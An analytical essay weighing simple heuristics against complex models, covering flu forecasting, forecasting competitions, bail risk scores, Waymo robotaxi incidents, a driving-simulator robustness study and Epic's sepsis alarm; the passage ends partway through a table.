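Swine flu arrived in spring 2009, and for months Google Flu Trends underestimated doctor visits. It had learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer. The engineers responded by increasing the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. The engineers asked whether their model was too simple and updated it in 2013 and 2014. Google closed it in 2015.

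The two failures of Google Flu Trends had different causes. The 2009 flu season was unusual. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that, in the later failure, people may have searched for flu because they had seen it in the news. If so, the same searches now corresponded to fewer sick people, which is concept shift, and more data from before the change could not have corrected the model. The first two versions of the model also became less accurate the longer they were in use. Nobody outside Google can say how much each cause contributed, because the company never published the search terms or the exact changes to the model.

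### This week equals last week

Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues compared Google's model with a rule they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. The rule has no parameters and uses one data point.

Suppose 1% of doctor visits are for flu in an ordinary spring week, and a new virus triples that rate the next week. A seasonal model would still predict 1%, the normal rate for the time of year.

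| Week | Actual rate | Seasonal model | Its error | Last week's rate | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.4 | 3.0% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 2.2 | 3.3% | 0.2 |
| **Average error** | | | **1.65** | | **0.63** |

Neither method predicts the virus. The rule is as wrong as the seasonal model in week 2, but it makes this error only once, because by week 3 its data already include the virus's effects.

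On the real figures from March 2007 to August 2015, the rule missed by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. As a share of the actual rate, the mean error was 9% for the rule and 20% for Google. The rule was more accurate in every year, and it was closer in most weeks in all ten CDC regions. Google's first update didn't help, as the model's average error afterward was still 0.38 points.

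The researchers also tried a rule that predicts the figure from the same week of the previous year. It also uses one data point and no parameters, but it missed the swine flu, and its average error was 0.73 points, almost twice Google's. The recency rule was more accurate than Google's model and this equally simple rule was less accurate, so simplicity alone can't explain the recency rule's success.

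The better explanation is adaptability, as Castle (2021) argues in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*. A model that has learned a normal level keeps predicting it after the level shifts, and its errors persist until somebody notices. Last week's figure already reflects the change, even if nobody has identified or measured its cause. Castle thinks engineers can build the same adaptability into complex models.

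### Did the rule see figures that did not exist yet?

The CDC's reporting delay raises two objections to the comparison. The first is that the rule might have used a report before it was out. This is not a problem on a Friday, when last week's report has just appeared and the current week, which ends on Saturday, has no official figure yet. The second is that the comparison leaves out the value of having an estimate earlier. Google updated its estimate every day, whereas on a Monday the latest official report covers the week before last, so the rule would have to use a figure two weeks old. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared the rule with Google's final estimate for each week, which it presumably made on the Saturday.

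The other objection did change the result. The CDC revises its first figures as late reports come in, and the main comparison gave the rule last week's revised figure, which no forecaster could have had at the time. The epidemiologists Kandula and Shaman pointed this out in 2019. Katsikopoulos and colleagues obtained the first-published figures and repeated the test, leaving out 56 weeks, nearly all in summer, for which those figures were unavailable.

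| Forecast | Error with revised figures | Error with first-published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 0.20 points (9%) | 0.27 points (13%) |
| Regression on last week's figure | about 0.20 points | 0.24 points (12%) |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 points (20%) | 0.42 points (20%) |

The rule's error is still smaller than Google's, but it is now about two-thirds as large instead of half. With the figures that forecasters actually had, a two-parameter regression also did slightly better than the rule. This test is fairer, but it appears only in a footnote. Gigerenzer's 2023 article gives the 9%, as does *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer*, a report on his research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

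### Was Google's model a fair opponent?

Google Flu Trends, built in the 2000s, was a weighted sum of search terms and did not have last week's official figure. Comparing it with the rule is therefore partly a comparison of their data. The regression in the table supports this, since it learned its parameters from past data but matched the rule because it used the same recent figure. A fairer test would give modern methods recent figures too.

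Gigerenzer summarizes two such tests. Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared the rule with a neural network, two linear models and a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. None of them beat the rule at forecasting one to two weeks ahead. At three to four weeks, the rule lost its predictive power and the neural network predicted best. The other study covered February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the spread of flu. Its researchers trained some models on records since 2010 and others only on records since January 2020. Exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which the latest weeks count most, gave the best forecasts, and none of the other models consistently beat the rule.

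Gigerenzer reads these results as support for recency, and he has good reason to for forecasts one to two weeks ahead. But the CDC's reports are also delayed by roughly one to two weeks, so those forecasts mostly estimate what has already happened. Forecasts three to four weeks ahead are closer to what he calls real prediction, and the complex model predicted better at that range.

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published four commentaries on the flu paper. All four endorsed testing complex models against simple ones, but they disputed what the result proved.

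Castle's main objection is that Katsikopoulos and colleagues mistake adaptability for simplicity. She also warns, with COVID-19 in mind, that the rule "cannot hope to forecast" while an epidemic is growing exponentially. If the rate doubles every week, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, last week's figure is always half of what is needed. In their reply, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, tested a formula that another researcher had proposed, which adds part of the latest change:

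prediction = last week + a · (last week − the week before).

With a = 0 this is the original rule. With a = 1 it assumes that the latest change will repeat, so it still falls behind when growth accelerates, but in the doubling epidemic it is only 25% short, predicting 6 when the truth is 8. On the flu data, the average error was between 0.172 and 0.198 points for every value of a from 0 to 1, so the result against Google does not depend on a lucky choice of rule.

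Castle also denies that big data must lead to overfitting. If a forecaster tests 10,000 irrelevant variables and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, about one will pass. Katsikopoulos and colleagues replied that Google had cut 50 million search terms to 45 and still failed. That doesn't refute Castle, because Google chose its terms by another procedure, and at Castle's threshold about 5,000 of 50 million irrelevant terms would remain. Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue more convincingly that no method of selecting variables can deal with an unforeseen shock.

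Ben Taieb and Taylor criticize the paper for testing only one series and for giving single-number forecasts without a range of uncertainty. Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that ranges would be useful but say that producing accurate ones is a challenge for any model. Ben Taieb and Taylor also recommend ensembles, which combine the forecasts of several models so that some of their errors cancel. They cite two studies in which ensembles forecast flu more accurately than the individual models, and another in which ensembles consistently beat simple benchmarks.

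Moss argues in his commentary that the more important question is what the forecast is for. A hospital or a ministry can do little with one week's notice. Decisions may also change the epidemic, so a government considering compulsory face masks needs one forecast with masks and another without. The recency rule cannot take masks into account. Epidemic models that track how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered can give both forecasts, though Moss grants that fitting them to data can be extremely hard. He would keep the rule as a baseline, as the CDC's forecasting contest does. A fourth commentary, *The need to justify complexity* (2022), makes a similar argument and sets three criteria that a complex method should meet before anyone prefers it to a simple one.

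### Forecasting competitions

One disease in one country is a narrow basis for a general rule, but forecasters have compared methods on far more data. In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported that simple methods had beaten complex ones on 111 time series. Many statisticians did not believe the result, so Makridakis organized competitions that anyone could enter. The fourth, M4, covered 100,000 series and 61 methods.

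Both sides cite M4. Katsikopoulos and colleagues say that the later competitions gave results similar to the first. Castle replies that the winner of M4 was a highly complex method that used big data. Both statements can be true, because a complex method can win while many other complex methods do badly. The winner also combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a simple rule that follows recent values.

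Ben Taieb and Taylor explain why the top M4 entries could be complex. Forecasters traditionally fitted a separate model to each series, and a short series has enough data to estimate only a few parameters. The leading M4 entries trained one model on all the series together. In the shop example, this is like learning from thousands of shops how sales usually rise and fall, instead of choosing between one shop's record and a common average. For flu, a single model could learn from many regions, where the disease spreads at different speeds, and Katsikopoulos and colleagues called this an excellent direction for research. The flu tests end in 2022, so they can't show how the forecasting models of 2025 and 2026 would compare.

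Green and Armstrong (2015) found that complexity increased forecast error by 27% on average across 97 published comparisons. This is strong evidence against assuming that complex methods are better, but the average covers many kinds of task and predates the winner of the M4 forecasting competition.

Simple rules have also matched or beaten statistical models in business. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm treated customers as lost if they had bought nothing for nine months. This rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers, compared with 27% for a statistical model fitted to past purchases. At the clothing firm the figures were 17% and 25%, and at an online CD shop the two methods tied. A later study of 60 data sets, including purchases and hospital admissions, also found the rule more accurate than random forests and regression.

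Gigerenzer worked with the Bank of England on a chain of three questions for assessing banks. An inspector asks whether a bank's capital is less than 4.1% of its assets, then whether its market value is less than 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets, and finally whether its loans to retail customers exceed 1.4 times their deposits. She raises a red flag at the first yes. On the banks that failed in the 2008 crisis, the chain did about as well as a standard regression. A regulator can also easily see when a bank is gaming the chain.

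Simple rules with a good record can also fail. Katsikopoulos and colleagues praise a checklist for predicting US presidential elections that the historian Allan Lichtman finalized in 1984. It pointed to Donald Trump in 2016, but in 2024 it pointed to Kamala Harris, who lost.

### Predictions in court

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or must pay bail, which often means jail for the poor. Some judges use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant. Gigerenzer contrasts COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, with a score that Jung, Concannon and colleagues published in 2020 to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date.

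Jung and colleagues had 165,000 cases with 64 features each. They selected the most useful features by computer, fitted a regression to those alone, and rounded the weights to small whole numbers, which left two features.

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

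In the study, a defendant with more than 3.5 points would face bail. A 25-year-old who has never missed a court date has 2 points and would be released without bail, but with one missed date he would have 4 points and face bail. Age gives at most 3 points, so nobody would face bail for being young alone, and nobody over 50 would face it, whatever their record. Anyone can work out these consequences, and a judge who disagrees with them can say which number to change.

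According to Gigerenzer, the score matched machine-learning models that used all 64 features and outperformed the judges. Comparing it with the models is straightforward, but comparing it with the judges is harder because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court. Any estimate of how well a different rule would have done therefore depends on assumptions about those defendants.

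Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS, despite its complexity, predicted reoffending no more accurately than online workers with little or no experience of the task. A simple linear formula using only age and number of previous convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS. Perhaps nobody can predict reoffending well from the information available, in which case complex and simple methods will have similar, modest accuracy.

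Neither study tested what happens when conditions change. The weights in the two-feature score came from a large set of past cases, as they did in the complex models. If a court began sending reminders by text message, fewer people would miss their dates and the threshold of 3.5 might be too strict. A simple score is no better protected from such a change than a complex one, though a court could adjust it without hiring the company that wrote the program. The court evidence therefore supports simple rules because they are transparent and lose little or no accuracy, which is a weaker claim than the one about the flu.

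### When each side wins

Castle's analysis lets us calculate how large a change must be before last week's figure alone predicts better than a long average. Suppose that each week's figure is a fixed level plus independent chance variation with variance σ². A forecaster who averages n past weeks has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/n). One who uses only last week's figure has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the chance variation in last week's figure is added to that in this week's. While the level stays fixed, the error of a long average is therefore only slightly more than half as large.

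Now the level jumps by d. In the first week both forecasters miss the jump. In the following weeks the error of the long average is about σ²(1 + 1/n) + d², until enough new weeks have entered it, while the error of the recency rule is back to 2σ². Recency is then better if

d² > σ²(1 − 1/n),

that is, if the jump is larger than about one standard deviation of the usual weekly variation. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points and a hundred weeks of records, the squared errors before the jump are 0.09 for the average and 0.18 for the rule. After a jump of 2 points they are about 4.09 and 0.18.

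The rule is thus slightly less accurate in ordinary weeks and much more accurate after a large shift. This trade-off favors the rule when shifts are frequent or large and new figures arrive quickly, but not when the level rarely moves, when the forecaster must look several weeks ahead, or when she has many related series to learn from. A comparison of economic forecasts fits this pattern. William Sherden concluded in 1998 that economists predicted very stable quantities such as government spending better than simple rules did, but that simple rules were better for volatile ones such as interest rates. The two were about equally accurate on economic growth, which is between these in volatility.

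Sherden's comparison supports Gigerenzer's stable-world principle better than the flu does, because it covers both ends of the scale. But it is easier to know that interest rates are volatile than that a new virus is about to arrive, and the size of d is unknown until after the jump. A forecaster can limit the damage by combining the approaches, for example by adjusting a complex model's forecast for its latest error. Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept such hybrids, though Gigerenzer warns that they are less transparent. Outside forecasting, Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, combined a language model with simple heuristics to identify the object meant in an ambiguous request, and report that the combination beat purely data-driven systems.

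## Can a car drive itself outside a controlled environment?

Last week's flu figure is a good forecast because new figures arrive soon enough to correct it. A driver gets feedback even sooner, because she forecasts only a few seconds ahead, such as whether a van will pull out or a cyclist will swerve. But she makes such forecasts about strangers all day, and a single bad one can kill someone. Gigerenzer counts ordinary traffic among the uncertain situations, and he has predicted what this means for self-driving cars.

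### Level 4, Level 5 and a forecast in three parts

SAE International, a standards organization, grades automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 car does all the driving with nobody ready to take over, but only in certain areas or conditions, and it must stop safely by itself if something fails, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US. A Level 5 car would drive safely in the full range of conditions without human backup.

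Gigerenzer told Fractal that Level 5 cars will not come, because human drivers are unpredictable and AI handles uncertainty badly. He expects Level 4 cars to spread in restricted areas, but thinks they need a stable environment and more predictable people, which may eventually lead to humans being banned from driving. Melbourne PC User Group's *Book Review* describes his example of a small child at the edge of the road. A human driver who sees a parent beside the child knows that the child is less likely to run out. In his view, a car cannot make that judgement because it has no concept of a pedestrian.

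The first two parts of the forecast are a weak test of Gigerenzer's theory. He said himself that Level 4 cars already existed when he gave the interview. According to Technology and Society, John Krafcik, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, said in 2018 that he was not sure anyone would ever reach Level 5. If the head of the leading company made the same prediction, the fact that it came true doesn't favour Gigerenzer's explanation over an engineer's ordinary caution.

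The third part is more distinctive, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks is an obvious critic of it. He mocked a professor who wanted bystanders to change their behaviour to suit self-driving cars. Brooks replied that if everybody's behaviour is open to change, we could change it today and save the 35,000 people who die on US roads each year, without any robots.

### Where robotaxis run, and where they have had to stop

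Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"*, an early account of such services in Scientific American, describes fleets confined to well-mapped areas with clear weather, wide streets and moderate traffic.

Those limits have widened a good deal. By November 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers in five cities, and California had just permitted it to drive in the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). A year later it served 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). It had more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone.

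Waymo has done less well on freeways, where it first carried the public in November 2025, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Another Waymo engineer warned at the time that roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways.

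In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This kind of recall is a software update that doesn't require a trip to a garage. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from all the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

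Waymo also paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. In late November 2026, its passengers could ride on ordinary city streets in 15 areas but not on any freeway.

### Are they safer than human drivers?

In late 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Potter reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries over all its miles without a human driver on board. These are Waymo's own figures. Potter gives neither the number of miles nor the group of human drivers used for comparison, and both matter a great deal.

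Deaths are still too rare to settle the question. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025) reported that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, it would have reached roughly 240 million by November 2026, and the total is probably higher because the fleet has grown. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so the 35,000 annual deaths Brooks cites come to a little over one per 100 million miles. Over 240 million miles, average human drivers would have about three fatal accidents, but nearly a quarter of the time they would have one or none by chance. Even a Waymo record with no fatal accidents would therefore be only modest evidence.

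Injuries are common enough to count, but the injury rate for human drivers is harder to measure. Drivers don't report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The comparison also needs human drivers on similar roads. Waymo chooses its service areas and takes its cars off flooded streets and troublesome freeways, while people keep driving there. If the human average includes those places, it makes the robotaxi look safer than a fair comparison would.

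The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. The analysis is useful because Waymo did not carry it out. Raw counts can give the opposite impression. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, and Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026 involved a Waymo. Neither count is adjusted for miles driven or shows who was at fault.

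A third difficulty appears in a collision much like Gigerenzer's example of the child. In January 2026, a girl got out of a car in a queue near her elementary school in Santa Monica and hurried across the road between two cars. A Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes the company's reply that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The car would then have had more than five times as much kinetic energy.

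But the comparison assumes a starting speed of 17 mph. A car that started at just under 16 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). So the more important question may be whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into that question. A machine may react faster than any person and still be worse at guessing where a child might appear, and a model that starts with the child already in the road cannot show this.

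### The stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped briefly in front of such a bus, then turned and drove down its whole left side while children were getting off on the right. The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus* (2025) takes this account from a report by the regulator, NHTSA, which opened an investigation in October and wrote that, given the miles Waymo was covering, there had probably been other such incidents.

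On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo about 19 school bus incidents involving its cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car had started moving while a student was still crossing. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding or leaving buses. Four days later Tanya Topka of NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused, according to the district.

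Waymo explained the fault in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The sequence was as follows:

1. The car came upon a school bus with its signals on, and slowed down or stopped.
2. While it waited, the software predicted what the vehicles around it intended to do. A release that Waymo had deployed widely in mid-September changed the method of prediction, and the car now sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
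3. A separate feature, meant to keep the car from holding up such vehicles, made it drive on.
4. The car passed the bus with the stop arm still out.

The company's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying put for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of no collisions.

In the cases that the recall covers, the cars recognized the bus and slowed or stopped for it, whereas laboratory classifiers have mistaken an overturned bus for something else. A Waymo executive called the Atlanta incident an "edge case", but the company's chief safety officer says that its cars meet thousands of school buses every week. The software had one rule to wait for the bus and another to keep out of its way, and it followed the wrong one. Cummings (2021) had argued in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence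 in Safety-Critical Settings* that the difficulty of following rules lies in working out which stored rule applies at a particular time and place.

Gigerenzer could still argue that this failure partly supports his critique. The car chose the wrong rule because it misjudged what others on the road wanted, and anyone who has ridden a school bus knows that its driver does not want to move while children are getting off. He calls this kind of knowledge intuitive psychology. However, Waymo's software was new in September, while the buses, the law and the children were the same as in August.

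The recall report also doesn't explain all the violations. It links 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, when the Austin district alone had 19 cases. Atlanta's schools count their violations from May 2025, months before the faulty release. Violations continued after the update, and by late January 2026 Austin had recorded 23 and Atlanta nine.

In one of the later cases, described by the NTSB, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road on the morning of 12 January, the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a question to remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. The software was uncertain and its caution was justified, but the employee's answer was wrong.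 Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four while the Waymo waited and one just behind it.

Waymo said in January that it was confident it did better around school buses than people, noting that Austin had once recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At that rate, human drivers would commit about 5,000 violations in half a school year, compared with 23 for Waymo. Waymo would therefore have done better only if its cars made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Human violations have since fallen, so that share would now have to be higher. Waymo's share may be high enough, but the raw numbers don't show that it is.

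In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the remedy had worked. Most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, and the NTSB's investigation is still open.

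### A simulated road with a wall across it

Waymo publishes little about how its cars handle unfamiliar scenes, but academic researchers can create such scenes in a simulator. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven driving programs from recent research, none of them a commercial robotaxi system, in CARLA, the simulator that most academic groups use. The usual CARLA tests reuse scenarios from the programs' training, so a program may score well only because it remembers them. Treating such a score as evidence that the program can handle new scenes is what Gigerenzer calls the Russian tank fallacy.

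The researchers at the University of Tübingen built 100 pairs of short routes, about 219 metres each. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and goal. One contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or a familiar obstacle with an unfamiliar one. Any difference in the results must come from that change. The table shows how often each program completed a route successfully.

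| Program | What it has to go on | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras and a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera and a vision language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
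| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions of objects, from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | Exact positions of objects, from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The average success rate of the seven learned programs fell by 15 points, from 63% to 48%. The average relative drop was 22.8%.

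The programs failed worst when they had to do something they had rarely or never seen in training. The four best programs went from nearly perfect scores to zero when a wall blocked the road. In most versions, the wall was printed with a photograph of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its driving to the road in the picture. TransFuser++ drove into the wall even though it had lidar, which detects a solid wall regardless of what is printed on it. When a few pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases, often after describing a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

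The programs also depended on particular objects to recognize roadworks. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on a standard construction site, but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ instead failed completely when the sign was removed. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, so its failure was not a perception error. It had learned a shortcut, like the classifier that identified birds by the water in the background.

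Other changes did little harm. Three of the four best programs still obeyed stop signs covered with snow or stickers, and most ignored obstacles that were not in their way. The programs were better at slowing down for something unfamiliar ahead than at steering around it. In the animal scenes, two programs reacted properly more often to deer and zebras, which have long legs like a pedestrian's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

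The last row of the table supports Gigerenzer's critique less than it may seem to. The changes barely affected a program made of hand-written rules, but the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, to check that each one could be solved, and the program had perfect knowledge of where everything was. Its result shows only that people can write good rules for conditions they know are coming.

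The experiment is better evidence about learning from a narrow set of examples than about robotaxis. Most of these programs learned to drive from a simulator with few objects and situations, while Waymo has well over 100 million miles of real streets to learn from. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to real roads, only that a program that isn't robust in CARLA can't be expected to be robust outside it.

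### Do the limits confirm him, or does their widening refute him?

A reader on Gigerenzer's side can point out that nobody sells a Level 5 car, years after Musk first promised one for the following year. Existing self-driving cars work inside a boundary, and people watch over them from Michigan. The problems of 2026 also came from temporary arrangements that people make, such as roadworks, a police manoeuvre or a bus letting children off. Human drivers handle most of these by understanding what the other people are trying to do. Cummings argued in 2021 that machine learning can't reason this way, using experience and expectation to fill in missing information, and that collecting more examples for each new gap is "finger-in-the-dyke engineering".

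The freeway episode supports this reading most strongly. Waymo knew before it started that roadworks and police would be different on freeways, and it had more than 100 million miles of experience. It issued a recall for this fault, but five months later its cars drove into another construction zone. Engineers who think known faults can be repaired have to explain why this one recurred.

People even seem to be adapting to self-driving vehicles. Atlanta's school district has urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. Federal regulators have allowed driverless trucks to use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on a highway shoulder, since nobody is on board to set out the usual triangles.

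However, robotaxis now drive among jaywalkers, cyclists and impatient human drivers in Los Angeles and San Francisco. These streets are hardly stable worlds by Gigerenzer's definition, because nobody can list everything that might happen on them. Robotaxis expanded from five cities to 15 areas in a year without cities having to remove human drivers, and their crash rate fell over that time, by the Los Angeles Times' count. Gigerenzer's theory says that complex algorithms suit restricted and predictable places, but the restrictions turned out to be much easier to relax than he suggested.

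His forecast is also hard to prove wrong. It has no date, so the absence of Level 5 cars can always count in its favour, and it doesn't limit how large a "restricted area" can be. A service that covered every city in America but not the mountain passes would still be Level 4. One can widen the definition of a restricted area after each success, as with the definition of a stable world.

The evidence so far supports Gigerenzer's forecast about levels of automation, but only part of the reason he gave for it. Self-driving cars operate on city streets despite the unpredictable people there. But experience in the city did not carry over well to freeways, and a fix for one construction site did not reliably work at the next.

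### What observation would decide

Waymo keeps opening new areas, which allows a fairly clean test. In each one, someone outside the company would count crashes and traffic violations in the first million miles and compare them with Waymo's latest million miles elsewhere and with human drivers on the same roads. Suppose Waymo's cars commit ten serious violations per million miles at first in their earliest city, and the company gets the rate down to two. If the rate starts at nine in the next city and at nine again in the one after, little has carried over and each city needs its own fixes, as Gigerenzer would expect. If it starts at five and then at three, the cars are learning to drive in places they have not seen.

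The count has to include requests for remote help, because a company can otherwise hide a car's difficulties by having people in an office solve them. It should also list school buses, roadworks, police and floods separately. Most driving is uneventful, so an average over all miles can improve for years while the cars keep failing in these rare scenes. In the same way, an average over 200 photographs hid the ten on which the weather rule was always wrong.

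To pass the harsher test for Level 5, a company would have to remove the geographic boundary and the remote staff, let its cars go wherever and whenever people drive, including in snowstorms and on unmarked roads, and have serious crashes no more often than people do in the same conditions. That would refute Gigerenzer. Failing to do so by a particular year would not prove him right, but his explanation would be hard to reject if the first-million-mile figures stopped improving from one area to the next while the training data kept growing.

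## What follows for hospitals and military target recognition

Comparing each new city with the one before is still a proposal for robotaxis. Such comparisons are already possible in medicine, because hundreds of American hospitals use the same program to warn doctors of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Researchers have tested the program on patients from sites not involved in building it, which they call external validation. Armed forces have a similar problem with programs that look for targets, but they publish much less about their tests. In both fields, somebody has to decide when a program is good enough to use. Gigerenzer's advice to keep AI out of uncertain situations is one possible rule, and there are at least four others.

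### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

More than half of American hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which released its sepsis alarm in 2018. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a penalized logistic regression, which weights facts about a patient, adds them up and turns the sum into a score. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

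In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published their own test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used more than 38,000 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and defined sepsis much as the public insurer Medicare does. They excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for 18% of the patients, and only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%.

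The two AUCs differed largely because each side defined sepsis differently. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. As Singh put it, Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it, and clinicians miss some cases.

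The first version also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor orders them because she suspects sepsis, the score goes up, but she learns nothing new from the alert. This is a shortcut like the ruler beside the suspicious mole, because the cue reflects what a doctor already thinks. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adult inpatients that found the same timing problem. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had been tested or treated for sepsis, but by then doctors already suspected it.

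Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital must set its own. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's concession that a setting with fewer false alarms may miss more patients. Epic's reply addresses the false alarms but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

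This failure is weak evidence for the stable-world principle. The model was a weighted sum, about as simple as such programs get, and it could fail without any change in conditions because its makers had given it the wrong target to predict.

### What COVID-19 did to the alarm

In spring 2020 the mix of hospital patients changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the sepsis alarm's behaviour in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

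| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
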